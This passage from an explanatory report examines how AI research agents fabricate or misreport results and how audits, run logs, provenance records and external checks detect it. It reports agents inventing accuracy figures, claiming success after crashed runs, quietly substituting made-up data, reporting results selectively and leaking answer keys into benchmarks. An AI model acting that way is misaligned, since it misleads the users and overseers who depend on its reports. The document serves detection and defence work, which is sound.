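| Insufficient evidence | A results file containing 78, but no script that could have produced it |

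If a claim has several kinds of fabrication, the agent reports the one that comes first in the experiment: data, then procedure, then results. The last two verdicts in the table count as unverifiable. Under Chen and colleagues' instructions, the agent may not call a claim fabricated merely because code is missing. This rule protects researchers who released incomplete files, but the tool would also normally class a requested estimate as unverifiable if it was no longer labelled as an estimate. If the repository contains a working training script and the agent gets 78.1% from it, the tool might even mark the estimate as verified.

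Chen and colleagues applied the tool to 144 papers that had code. The papers came from three automated research systems and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers written mainly by AI. Of 6,978 claims, the tool verified 50.0%, could not verify 28.8% and labeled 21.2% as fabricated.

| Source | Papers | Claims verified | Claims unverifiable | Claims fabricated | Papers with any fabrication |
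|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 30 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The accepted submissions look better than the rejected ones partly because the tool could check so few of their claims. The tool judged 37% of the claims it could settle to be fabricated. FARS, the newest system, had almost no fabricated claims.

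"Fabricated" is also a broad term here, covering wrong formulas, programming errors and results reported for the wrong run. The most common reason for an experiment-fabrication verdict, in 44.6% of cases, was that simulated or typed-in values had replaced part of the experiment. These cases make up about 7.5% of all claims. One paper, for instance, reported a success rate of 85.5% ± 4.5, which its script produced by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85.

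### Why precision says nothing about missed cases

Six researchers checked the fabrications that the tool had found in 30 of the papers. They confirmed 142 of 144, which gives

precision = confirmed fabrications / flagged fabrications = 142/144 = 98.6%

To know how many fabrications the tool missed, they would also need its recall:

recall = confirmed fabrications / all fabrications in the papers = 142/?

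Chen and colleagues didn't measure the tool's recall, because someone would have had to check every claim by hand. If the papers contained 150 fabrications, the tool found 95% of them, and if they contained 1,000, it found 14%. Its precision is 98.6% either way.

Their data suggest, however, that the tool misses many cases. The 98.6% is for a version that uses Claude Code as the coding agent. A second version, which uses OpenAI's Codex, flagged 337 fabrications in the same 30 papers, and the researchers confirmed 270 of them. If both versions divided the papers into claims in the same way, the Claude Code version found at most 142 of those 270, or 53%. In that case, the true share of fabricated claims could be well above 21.2%.

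Chen and colleagues preferred the Claude Code version because it produced fewer false positives. It flagged 1,027 claims in the Agents4Science papers as fabricated, and the conference's AI reviewers criticised only 13.8% of them. Most of the reviews that criticised these claims had noticed contradictions within the paper, and very few had compared the paper with its code.

### What run logs add

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2 for four faults that are hard to see in a finished paper:

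- choosing benchmarks that are easy to do well on
- data leakage, which means letting the test data influence training
- reporting only the most flattering measure of performance
- comparing many variants on the test data and reporting the best one

Luo and colleagues invented a task to rule out remembered answers. Each example is a row of symbols with different shapes and colours, and a hidden rule determines whether the row is acceptable. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place.

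In an evaluation of AI Scientist-v2, 20% or 30% of the test labels were deliberately made wrong to catch leakage. Even a system that found the hidden rule would then score only 80% or 70%, so a higher score would show that something had gone wrong. AI Scientist-v2 exceeded the limit in 5 of 20 runs and reported 100% in three of them. It had used only part of the data or generated its own, rather than benefiting from leakage, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this.

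The limit doesn't catch every substitution. In one run, Agent Laboratory also made up a dataset but reported only 66%, below the limit of 70%. Luo and colleagues found the substitution by looking beyond the paper. The reason recorded in the system's log was faster training or prototyping.

A test for selective reporting gave each system five finished experiments with their test scores reversed, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. AI Scientist-v2 never chose that experiment before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. In the classifier table, selective reporting could produce a 78.6% that was actually measured but was the highest of twenty runs by luck. A log of all twenty runs would reveal the selection, which the table alone would not.

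Luo and colleagues then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the faults. For each fault, the model judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Flattering measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Best of many variants | 53.5% | 70.0% |
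| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the paper alone, the model did about as well as chance. Adding the logs and code raised its F1 score from 0.48 to 0.75, but the model received both together, so the figures don't show which helped more. The systems rarely or never leaked data or misused measures on their own, so Luo and colleagues inserted many of these faults by hand and altered the logs to match. Inserted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

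The numbers in Luo and colleagues' study mostly came from real runs, so the study is only indirect evidence about numbers that nobody measured. A missing training run should be easier to spot in a log than a subtle leak, but the study didn't test that.

The value of a log as evidence also depends on who recorded it. If software outside the agent's control recorded every command, and the record contains no training, then the agent measured nothing. If the user has only the files that the agent chose to save, a missing log is weak evidence that nothing was measured, and the agent could have invented any log that is present. *ReproBridge* (2026) describes an auditor that makes such a log harder to fake. It traces each number to its output, execution record and script, and uses timestamps to check that they appeared in the right order. It also compares the files' hashes, short codes that change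 if anyone edits a file.

### When the code runs but the experiment has changed

A complete log may show a successful run of an experiment other than the one requested. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent reproduce 30 well-known machine-learning methods. They report problems in 17 of the attempts. In 16 of these, the agent left part of the experiment unfinished. In six, it changed the procedure without permission, for example by training on less data.

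In one attempt, the agent was supposed to train a method for controlling simulated robots. All nine runs crashed, but the agent reported success based on a much simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart. In another, it trained a vision transformer, the type of network ViT-B/16 is, on a small dataset without the large-scale pretraining the method requires. Accuracy was 20 percentage points lower, and conventional networks scored higher. An agent that did this for the classifier table would put ViT-B/16 last based on a real measurement.

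Yu and colleagues' auditing system, ABE-Ralph, compares each attempt with a specification fixed in advance. This file lists the datasets, the baselines, the essential parts of the method, the expected scores and the time budget. If the processor runs out of memory, the agent may process fewer images at a time, but it may not shrink them. The system then makes three checks. The first compares the scores with the published ones:

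sign(m − b) = sign(m* − b*) and |m − m*| / |m*| ≤ ε

Here m and b are the new scores of the method and the baseline, m* and b* are their published scores, and ε is the tolerance. The method must beat the baseline if it did so in the original paper, and its score must be close to the published one. In the second check, a language model compares the agent's report with the paper's main claims. In the third, a program searches the code for the essential parts of the method.

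For the classifier table, a specification could require training on ImageNet-1K for 100 passes with full-size images. Checking the log against it would reveal a run that stopped after ten passes. Comparing scores with published results wouldn't work for a new recipe, because it has none.

The system is weaker in practice than the formula suggests. The first check in the paper's pseudocode only looks for the expected datasets and methods in the results file. It doesn't compare the scores, and its outcome doesn't affect the final decision. The third check can confirm that a component is in the code, but not that the program uses it correctly. GPT-4.1 wrote the sample specification in the paper, and any mistake in it would carry over into the audit. Yu and colleagues give no precision or recall against human judgements, so the 17 attempts are better treated as a collection of cases than as a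 measured failure rate.

### What a rerun can settle

*ScientistOne* (2026) describes an audit that reruns each submitted solution and accepts the paper's score if the new score matches it within a tolerance for noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of σ√2. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, σ is about 0.1 points, so two real runs should differ by more than 0.28 points about one time in twenty.

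In the earlier example of a crashed run, the agent invented 78.4% when the real value was 78.1%. That 0.3-point difference is barely outside the tolerance, and a change of software or hardware could also produce it. An invented 78.2% would pass easily. But noise probably explains few of the fabrications FabScore found, because only about 21 of its 1,479 fabrication verdicts came from a rerun that gave a different number.

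Reruns are also expensive. *ReproBridge* allows up to 24 hours on eight H100 processors for each paper. Repeating the 110-hour recipe for ResNet-50 takes another 110 hours on the same machine, but a user can do part of the work:

- If the agent saved the trained network, the user can score it on the test images in minutes. This confirms the accuracy but doesn't prove that the agent trained the network, since it could have downloaded one.
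- The user can repeat the first of the 600 passes, which takes about 11 minutes, and compare the result with the start of the log. With the same code, data and seed, the two should nearly match. This doesn't show that the training finished.

### Errors by model judges

Most of these audits rely on a language model, which also makes mistakes. Given logs and code, Gemini found 78.3% of the faults in Luo and colleagues' test, but it also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If 20 of 100 projects had a certain fault, a model with those rates would correctly flag about 16 of them and wrongly flag 24 of the other 80, so 60% of its alarms would be false.

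FabScore's precision depended heavily on the model used. It was 98.6% with Claude Code and 80.1% with Codex, on the same papers and with the same instructions. Codex's main mistake was to call an experiment fabricated when the researchers thought there wasn't enough evidence to decide.

*ScientistOne* reduces such errors in one of its checks by taking a majority vote over several runs of the judge. If three judgements were each 30% likely to be a false alarm and their errors were independent, a majority vote would cut the chance of a false alarm to 22%. Repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is probably smaller.

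A reader can catch many of the remaining false alarms, because FabScore's agent has to name the files and code behind each verdict. The reader can open the script and check whether it sets the accuracy to 0.78. If the agent misses a fabrication, it doesn't name any files or code for it, so the reader would have to search the whole repository.

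## How can a system prevent estimates from being reported as results?

An unlabelled estimate is hard to recognise in a finished table, so a system should label it from the start and keep the label attached. Suppose the user asks for the classifier table and allows training this time. ResNet-50 finishes at 78.1% and EfficientNet-B0 at 77.4%, but ViT-B/16 runs out of memory in the third of its 100 passes. The agent had estimated 76% for ViT-B/16 before the run. The report should contain the two measured accuracies and must not present the 76% as a measured result.

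### Leaving a cell blank

The agent needs a permitted way to report that it has no measured accuracy for ViT-B/16, preferably with a reason such as "out of memory". In Usman's test, such an option stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing answers but did not stop the smaller models.

Software can also respond automatically when a result is missing. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes data-to-paper, a system that analyses a dataset and writes a paper about it. The system instructs its writing model to put "[unknown]" wherever a number is missing, and aborts the whole run if it finds that placeholder in the text. Aborting is reasonable when a run takes about an hour, as it did in their tests. For the classifier table, aborting would throw away two good results because of one crash, so printing "not run" in the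 empty cell makes more sense.

Developers could also reward such admissions in training, for example by giving "not run" zero points and deducting points for an invented accuracy figure. There is much less evidence for rewards than for better forms. In November 2026, Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues published a study in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports that once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. This suggests that agents will report disappointing results when they lose no credit for doing so. But reporting a negative result from a completed experiment is different from admitting that a run failed, and the change was to the agents' incentives, not their training.

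The system also has to keep a blank for a missing result distinct from a zero. Maier mentions that agents in the study plotted thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement. These errors occur when a service refuses requests that arrive too fast, and perhaps the agents' code scored each refused request as a wrong answer. Recording ViT-B/16's crash as 0% accuracy would be the same mistake.

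### Calculating and timing

An agent has no reason to guess a parameter count, because a few lines of code can print it in seconds.

The software that launches a training run can record when it starts and ends. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's agents gave almost exact answers about elapsed time when they had a tool that reported it. Recorded times also help estimate how long the run that crashed would have taken. If ViT-B/16's two complete passes took 36 minutes, 100 passes would take about 30 hours. This is still an estimate, since nobody has trained the network for 100 passes, but it reflects the speed of the user's own machine, which an agent would otherwise have to guess.

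Timing needs some care, because the beginning of a run is often slower than the rest. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATTUNE*, describe an Amazon system that looks for faster ways to train language models. It discards the first training steps, which include start-up work, and calculates the speed of the others as

speed = total tokens / (number of processors × total time)

Dividing total tokens by total time keeps short steps from counting too much. Suppose one processor handles 4,000 tokens in 4 seconds and then 1,000 tokens in 0.25 seconds. The formula gives 5,000 / 4.25, or about 1,176 tokens per second. Averaging the speeds of the two steps would give 2,500, more than twice as much.

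### A record for every number

Each number then goes into a record with its unit, its status and its source. For the classifier table, the records might look like this (the training times are made up):

| Classifier | Quantity | Value | Unit | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Accuracy | 78.1 | % | Measured | Run 1, results file |
| ResNet-50 | Parameters | 25,557,032 | count | Computed | Counting script |
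| ResNet-50 | Training time | 15.0 | hours | Measured | Run 1, clock |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Accuracy | 77.4 | % | Measured | Run 2, results file |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Parameters | 5,288,548 | count | Computed | Counting script |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Training time | 13.5 | hours | Measured | Run 2, clock |
| ViT-B/16 | Accuracy | – | % | Missing | Run 3, out of memory in pass 3 |
| ViT-B/16 | Accuracy | 76 | % | Estimated | Agent, before run 3 |
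| ViT-B/16 | Parameters | 86,567,656 | count | Computed | Counting script |
| ViT-B/16 | Training time | 30 | hours | Estimated | Two timed passes of run 3 |

The "computed" status is for quantities that known inputs fully determine. A count printed by code would also qualify as a measurement, but labeling it "computed" lets readers know that anyone can check it without training a network. The 30-hour figure was also calculated, but it remains an estimate because it is a prediction about passes that never ran.

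The system keeps two records for ViT-B/16's accuracy, one showing that the run crashed and one holding the estimate of 76%. If it kept only one value per cell, the estimate would appear in place of the missing measurement.

A number calculated from other numbers should have the same status as its least reliable input. ResNet-50's lead over ViT-B/16 is 78.1 − 76 = 2.1 points, but one of those two numbers is an estimate, so the lead is also an estimate. Without this rule, the system could label the lead as a "computed" result even though it depends on a guess.

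*ScientistOne* describes a working system with a similar label. Its writing stage tags every factual claim with a pointer to a line in a log, a score file, a citation or an ablation result. Ordinary code then checks that the reported score matches the best run and that every file named in a tag exists. If the code can't trace a baseline to the system's notes on the literature, the baseline must be labeled "ESTIMATED".

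When the researchers reran the system's solutions, all 12 scores they checked matched the papers. For the worst of the other systems they tested, only 42% of papers passed. But with only 12 checks, a system that got one paper in five wrong would still pass them all about 7% of the time. The systems also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tags contributed.

ScientistOne removes the tags from the finished paper in its last step. Anyone copying the design should keep the "ESTIMATED" marks, because the paper's reader is the one who needs them.

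### Who writes the record?

If the agent labels its own numbers, it can mark an estimate of 76% as "measured". The system should therefore assign that label, and only when a finished run's output contains the value.

Some systems already prevent the agent from controlling the record. In *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), the agent orders experiments from a laboratory through a small set of commands, and only the laboratory writes the list of jobs. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes agents that run in restricted environments, where they can't change the software that checks their work.

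*K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that records provenance by observation. For each action, it stores which files the agent read and wrote, along with a fingerprint of their contents, so it doesn't depend on the agent to declare them. For files above 512 megabytes, it stores only the size and a timestamp instead of a fingerprint. ViT-B/16's parameters take up about 346 megabytes, but a saved copy that includes Adam's running records would be about a gigabyte, so the recorder wouldn't detect a change that left the size and timestamp the same. When the assistant hands work to a specialist agent, the application doesn't record that work directly, but reconstructs the steps later from the specialist's own record. This is a weakness because an estimate may lose its label in the handoff.

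An instruction is a much weaker safeguard than a record the agent can't edit. The prompt in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) requires every number in a paper to trace back to the research record. Lee and colleagues gave their agents a similar rule, but most of the resulting papers broke it.

### Letting code insert the numbers

Even if results are recorded correctly, a model can introduce errors when it retypes the numbers. The data-to-paper software labels every number in the results that the writing model receives. The model has to link each number it writes to one of these labels, and a program checks that every number has a matching link. A reader can click on a number in the finished paper and follow it to a table, then to an output file, then to the lines of code that produced the file.

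Writers often need numbers that aren't in any file, such as a difference between two results. For these, the model writes a formula and an explanation. Leaving out the links, ResNet-50's lead over EfficientNet-B0 would be

`\num(78.1 - 77.4, "ResNet-50 minus EfficientNet-B0")`

The software replaces this with 0.7 and lists the formula in an appendix, so the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic and anyone who checks the paper later can see the calculation.

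The model can also avoid typing digits. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention that some agents insert computed values through macros, which are named placeholders that the typesetting software fills in. The model might write "ResNet-50 reached {run1.accuracy}", and the software would replace the placeholder with 78.1%. If the placeholder also prints whether the value was measured or estimated, a sentence that reports the third classifier's estimate as a result would come out as "ViT-B/16 reached 76% (estimated, not run)". The wording is awkward, but readers would still know that the number is an estimate.

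A model can still choose the wrong placeholder and put EfficientNet-B0's accuracy in a sentence about ResNet-50. The number would be copied correctly but attributed to the wrong classifier. In tables, code can prevent this by filling in the whole row, taking the classifier's name and its accuracy from the same record.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system in which a single command regenerates every reported number, table and figure without calling a model. The agent can add to its run records but not change them, and it must save its plans before starting the experiments. Readers can run the command to check that the paper matches the stored data, without trusting any model's account of it.

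### AI Scientist-v2's rule for figures

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to figures. The system requires its experiment scripts to save losses and accuracies as arrays in files. A model later writes a program to draw the final figures, and its prompt tells it to use the existing files and not to "hallucinate data".

*[AI-Scientist-v2] Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, a walk-through of the code, explains that the plotting model receives file locations instead of the arrays, so its program has to load the file at run time to draw a curve. The software also removes a field with the headline scores from the summaries it gives the model. The walk-through concludes that the model can't rewrite the numbers because it can't read them.

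Hiding the arrays from the model removes the most likely source of copying errors, because the model has no long list of digits to retype. Copying errors and invented results are still possible, though. The prompt allows the model to copy single numbers from the summaries, and a model that writes a program can type an invented list of accuracies into it, even though the prompt forbids this.

Software could enforce the rule more strictly by running the plotting program twice, changing the arrays in the files before the second run. If a curve stayed the same, its data didn't come from the files.

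The rule also covers only the figures. In Luo and colleagues' tests, AI Scientist-v2 sometimes generated its own data. A plotting program that loads such data will plot it accurately, even though it comes from an experiment that no one requested.

### ATTUNE's checks outside the agent

ATTUNE goes further and applies fixed rules to the experiments themselves. A coding agent proposes a change to the training software's settings and launches a short run to see whether training gets faster. Ordinary scripts, which the agent doesn't control, decide whether the measurement counts:

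1. Before the run, a script copies the original job and changes only the settings under test. It looks these up in a registry that the agent can't edit, and refuses any change known to alter what the model learns.
2. After the run, a script compares the loss at the first training step with that of the original job. The two must agree to within 5%.
3. A new configuration replaces the current best only if it is faster by more than the normal variation between runs, usually 3%.
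4. A ledger records every run, including the failures. Scripts can add rows to it but not change them.

The third rule prevents false results that come from real measurements. If an agent tries twenty equally fast configurations once each, one will look a few per cent faster than the others by chance. On one of the eight public training recipes that Fan and colleagues tested, ATTUNE's best candidate beat the original by less than the normal variation, so the system kept the original and reported a gain of zero. Under the same rule, the classifier report could include the claim that ResNet-50 beat EfficientNet-B0, because their gap of 0.7 points is well above the 0.28 points that two runs of ResNet-50 should rarely exceed.

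Fan and colleagues tested the first two rules on runs whose correct verdict they already knew:

| Runs | Example | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate runs | The original job, repeated | 460 of 460 |
| Faults in the settings | A setting that changes what the model is trained to do | 29 of 29 |
| Code faults that change the model's output | Training labels shifted by one token | 5 of 5 |
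| Other code faults, mostly in how training updates the model | Processors that fail to combine their updates | 0 of 9 |

Faults in the updates escape because the loss at the first step is computed before the model has been updated. Another missed fault shifted the loss mask, which selects the tokens that count towards the loss, by one token. This changed the loss by only 2%, within the 5% tolerance. Fan and colleagues accepted such misses because they wanted the checks never to reject a sound configuration. A stricter test that compares losses over many steps rejected 151 of 702 pairs of runs whose recipes were identical. Fan and colleagues also point out that ATTUNE is unlikely to cause such faults itself because it changes settings, not code. An agent that writes its own training script could introduce them.

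ATTUNE also shows that an agent can fail to follow a rule that exists only as an instruction. The agent was told that if a configuration ran out of memory, it should retry with memory-saving settings before giving up. On one model, only one of three searches did this for the configuration that mattered. That search found a speed-up of 54.7%, while the other two found 22.4% and 24.7%. Fan and colleagues conclude that software should also enforce the most important search rules, as it already does for the budget and the correctness checks.

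### A real run of the wrong experiment

All these safeguards establish where a number came from, but a number with an accurate record can still come from a flawed experiment. If the script for run 1 had accidentally tested ResNet-50 on images from its training data, the 78.1% would still be in the results file, with the right unit, the status "measured" and a working link.

In the largest example, the study of 936 agents, the agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files behind them. According to Maier, agents that audited the studies recalculated headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. The audits are good evidence that the main numbers matched the files, but they don't show that all 1.92 million links were right.

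The serious faults were in the code. One laboratory's agents had founded a journal, and its editor, also an agent, read the code behind three submissions. It found a gap between code and claims in each:

- A program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

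Matching the papers against their output files wouldn't have revealed any of this, because the files contained the flawed code's output. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

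Reading the paper was a poor substitute for running the code. The journal's reviewers, who saw only the text, found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because these mentioned the limitation. A guest editor then turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the stored data. The scripts overturned the main conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms the reviewers had called major and 24 of the 120 they had called minor. A system that tested only major criticisms would have missed those 24.

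Data-to-paper had similar trouble, with much older models. In ten papers where it chose its own question, all the tables correctly represented the output of the analysis, but two papers had fundamental errors. One drew conclusions that its analysis couldn't support, and the other analysed a social network incorrectly. When Ifargan and colleagues gave the system a broad goal that involved comparing several machine-learning models, 90% of the runs went wrong. With fewer models to compare, 10% to 20% did. The system wrote most of these papers before the researchers added the links from numbers to code, but the links wouldn't have prevented such errors. In the three runs where a person gave the system two or three one-sentence comments, the comments did prevent them.

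Agents can draw wrong general conclusions even from correct measurements. ATTUNE's agents wrote down lessons for later searches, such as which settings usually help. Fan and colleagues checked these lessons against the agents' own ledgers and found that about a fifth were wrong. One of the wrong lessons kept a later search from finding the best configuration. A person now reviews each lesson before the agents can reuse it.

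For the classifier table, the record should therefore also name the experiment that the user requested: ImageNet-1K, 100 passes, full-size images and the standard test set. Yu and colleagues' auditing system fixes such a specification in advance. Software can compare the requested settings with those of run 1 and refuse the status "measured" if, for example, the run stopped after ten passes. It can't confirm as easily that the script calculates accuracy correctly, so a person or another agent still has to read the code and test it on a case with a known answer. PyTorch's trained ResNet-50 would work, because the script should report an accuracy equal or very close to the published 80.858%.

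## How can estimates be calibrated against real runs, and when can they replace a run?

Readers can't judge how far to trust a number just because it is labeled as an estimate. They also need a comparison of the agent's earlier estimates with real runs. The comparison can also improve later estimates, because some errors repeat.

### Shrinking a predicted gain

An agent's predicted gains are often too large to take at face value. If the user has run enough of the suggested changes, two slopes show how far to shrink the predictions. The slope of the predictions against the real changes is

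b = covariance(predicted, real) / variance(real)

The slope of the real changes against the predictions, which is the correction factor, is

c = covariance(predicted, real) / variance(predicted)

Multiplying b by c gives the squared covariance divided by both variances, which is R². Therefore

c = R² / b

For Claude Opus 5.5, the slope is the 0.80 calculated earlier from Bansal and colleagues' published figures, so a user should read a predicted gain of 1 point as about 0.8. The slope corrects the size of the predictions but doesn't measure their accuracy. The same calculation gives 0.72 for both Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM-5.3, although GLM-5.3's predictions were much less accurate.

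Shrinking a model's predictions can make sense even if it underestimates large changes, because it may still overestimate the average gain. Suppose an agent predicts a gain of 1 point for each of four changes, and the real gains are 3, 1, 0 and −0.8 points. The agent underestimated the best change by two points, but its average prediction of 1 point was higher than the average real gain of 0.8.

A full correction also adds a constant. Because the constant in Bansal and colleagues' own line is close to zero, the constant for the reversed line is (1 − R²) times the average real change, or about half of that average. It is zero only if the changes neither help nor hurt on average. Half of the ideas in this study aimed to lower the score, so an agent that proposes only improvements will probably have a different average. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks, so users should fit their own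 line when they have enough runs.

### What a handful of runs can fix

Fitting a slope takes more runs than most users have. If the true values were those of Opus 5.5, the standard error of a slope fitted to n runs would be roughly

standard error = (c / r) × √((1 − R²) / (n − 2))

where r is the square root of R².

| Real runs | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 0.15 |
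| 100 | 0.08 |

After five runs, the user can hardly tell a slope of 0.8 from a slope of zero, so it makes more sense to start from the published 0.8 and use the first few runs to correct only the average error. If the agent's first five estimates were two points too high on average, the user can subtract two points from the next estimate.

This correction removes only errors that the estimates share. In the classifier example, the agent estimated 79% for ResNet-50 and 77% for EfficientNet-B0, and real runs gave 78.1% and 77.4%. The estimates were 0.25 percentage points too high on average, so the correction lowers the estimate for ViT-B/16 from 76% to 75.75%. Its real accuracy would have been 80.6%. The agent's error was specific to one type of network, so runs of other types couldn't reveal it.

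If the user runs only the candidates with the highest predictions, those predictions will all be similar, which makes the slope hard to estimate. Running a few candidates at random avoids this and can also reveal underestimates that would otherwise go unnoticed.

Models can also adjust their own estimates when they see results. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi 3 improved training datasets over many rounds. Before each evaluation after the first, they had to write down a predicted score, a range and a short reason. Their forecasts moved closer to the real scores after the early evaluations, and on a retrieval task the average errors were 0.64 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.55 for Kimi 3. The forecasts may have improved only because the scores were changing less by then, which would make them easier to predict. Writing the forecast down first is still good practice, because someone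 can later check its calibration.

### Records of earlier experiments

Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the records of earlier experiments directly in its prompt, each with the change that someone had made and the gain that followed. With records from the same setting, the average rank correlation between predicted and measured gains rose from 0.51 to 0.77. The predicted values improved as well:

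| What the experiments tried to improve | Records in the prompt | Average error without records | Average error with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model's mathematics | 180 | 1.58 points | 0.91 points |
| A model's programming | 34 | 5.98 points | 4.17 points |
| The speed of a finished model | 457 | 13.2 tokens per second | 1.3 tokens per second |

With records, Opus 5 also beat simple statistical methods that used the same records in all five settings.

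Records from other settings helped less. Wang and colleagues took five pretraining setups and predicted the results in each from 244 records of the other four. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, but the average error fell by only about 7%, and it rose in one setup. Records from other settings can therefore help an agent choose which experiments to try, but they are a poor basis for estimating the results.

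Records of past runs can also mislead. In one case, the setup already used the Muon optimizer, and the candidate change was a variant of Muon. A method that averages the most similar records predicted an improvement, because similar changes had mostly helped in setups without Muon. The score instead got worse by twice the predicted improvement. Opus 5 predicted this result almost exactly without any records, presumably because it read the starting recipe.

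In a comparison of 13 models on one of the pretraining setups, the best model without records had a rank correlation of 0.62, and the worst model with records had 0.64. Increasing Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting improved its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89.

Better predictions also led to better choices. When Opus 5 had to pick 3 of 16 experiments, the gain it lost by missing the best one fell by 58% on average if it had records from the same setting. In a longer search with 24 picks, the best gain it found was 15.8% higher with records from the same setting and 11.6% higher with records from other settings.

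Running hundreds of experiments just to calibrate an agent isn't worth the compute, since the 480 records for that setup took 8,572 hours of H100 time. But an agent that has already run experiments can get the records without extra runs if it keeps its results, including the failures.

### Forecasting from the first fifth of a run

An agent can also start a run and estimate only how it will end. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 682 public training runs of language models. Each forecaster saw the first 20% of a run's curve, along with the settings, a description and parts of the code, and predicted the rest. The researchers scored it by

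skill = 1 − (forecast error / error from repeating the last value)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and assuming that the curve stays flat scores 0.

| Runs | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning losses | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement-learning rewards | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs that individual users had published, often with sparse logs | 0.31 | 0.07 |

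Loss curves are smooth, so software with no information about the experiment can extend them almost as well as a language model can. The language models did clearly better on noisy rewards, and about a third of their advantage came from reading the description and code.

Related runs improved estimates much more than tools did. When the prompt also contained the three most similar runs from a database of 1,726, GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves fell by 39%. With a database of 17 runs, the error fell by about 10%, which could be due to chance. Letting the models run Python, and in some tests search the literature, changed their skill by at most 0.11 and cost 2 to 18 times as much.

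No method reliably spotted runs that were about to fail. When failure was only 2% of the planned training away, the best language models rated a failing run as riskier than a healthy one about 73% of the time. Used as an alarm, the best general monitor, a statistical model, caught 41% of failures while stopping up to one in five healthy runs. The language models did slightly worse.

Forecasts can still save training time when a user compares several recipes. If the user trains n candidates for 20% of their length and continues m of them, the cost relative to training all of them fully is

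relative cost = 0.2 + 0.8 × m/n

Continuing only one of the three image classifiers would take 47% of the training needed to finish all three. Zhao and colleagues replayed ten sets of pretraining runs this way. Continuing only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol expected to finish best gave a final loss that was above the best in the set by no more than 1% of the gap between the best and worst runs. Choosing the runs that were ahead at the 20% mark worked equally well only if a quarter or half of the runs in a set were continued, which took considerably more training. In the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning sets, the forecasts were no better than choosing the runs that were already ahead.

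A forecaster that reads the code can also anticipate events that the curve doesn't show yet. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that took effect only after 20% of training. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and picked the better run in all 36 pairs, while picking the current leader was right in 46% of pairs. The change froze part of the network, so the direction of its effect may have been easy to guess, but GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted the size closely. It forecast that the loss would rise by 0.098, and the actual rise was 0.116.

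### Predict, then verify

An agent can use estimates to choose which candidate to run. ForeAgent, described in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, works this way. At each step it proposes ten versions of a program, and a language model compares them in pairs and outputs a confidence score for each comparison. Only comparisons with a confidence of at least 0.7 count. ForeAgent then runs the winner and uses the measured score as the basis for the next step.

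On five scientific tasks, ForeAgent reached its best results in about a sixth of the time an ordinary agent needed and examined 3.2 times as many candidates. The share of human competitors it beat was also 6% higher. But ForeAgent discards nine of every ten proposals without running them, so it loses good programs that the model misjudges, as AutoML-Agent does.

That loss is smaller than it sounds, because real runs don't always identify the better program either. The program with the better score on held-out data also won on the final test data in 72.2% of pairs. The language model's predictions were right in 61.5% of pairs, and guessing would be right in 50%. The predictions therefore gave about half of a real run's advantage over guessing, in seconds instead of hours.

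### Running only the uncertain cases

A confidence threshold could also determine whether to run anything at all. *GPU Forecasters* proposes this for GPU kernels. Its language model assigns probabilities to eight ranges of speed-up, and the search accepts the forecast if the highest probability is above a threshold. Otherwise, it measures the kernel. Ko and colleagues similarly use their predictor's confidence to decide when to run a program.

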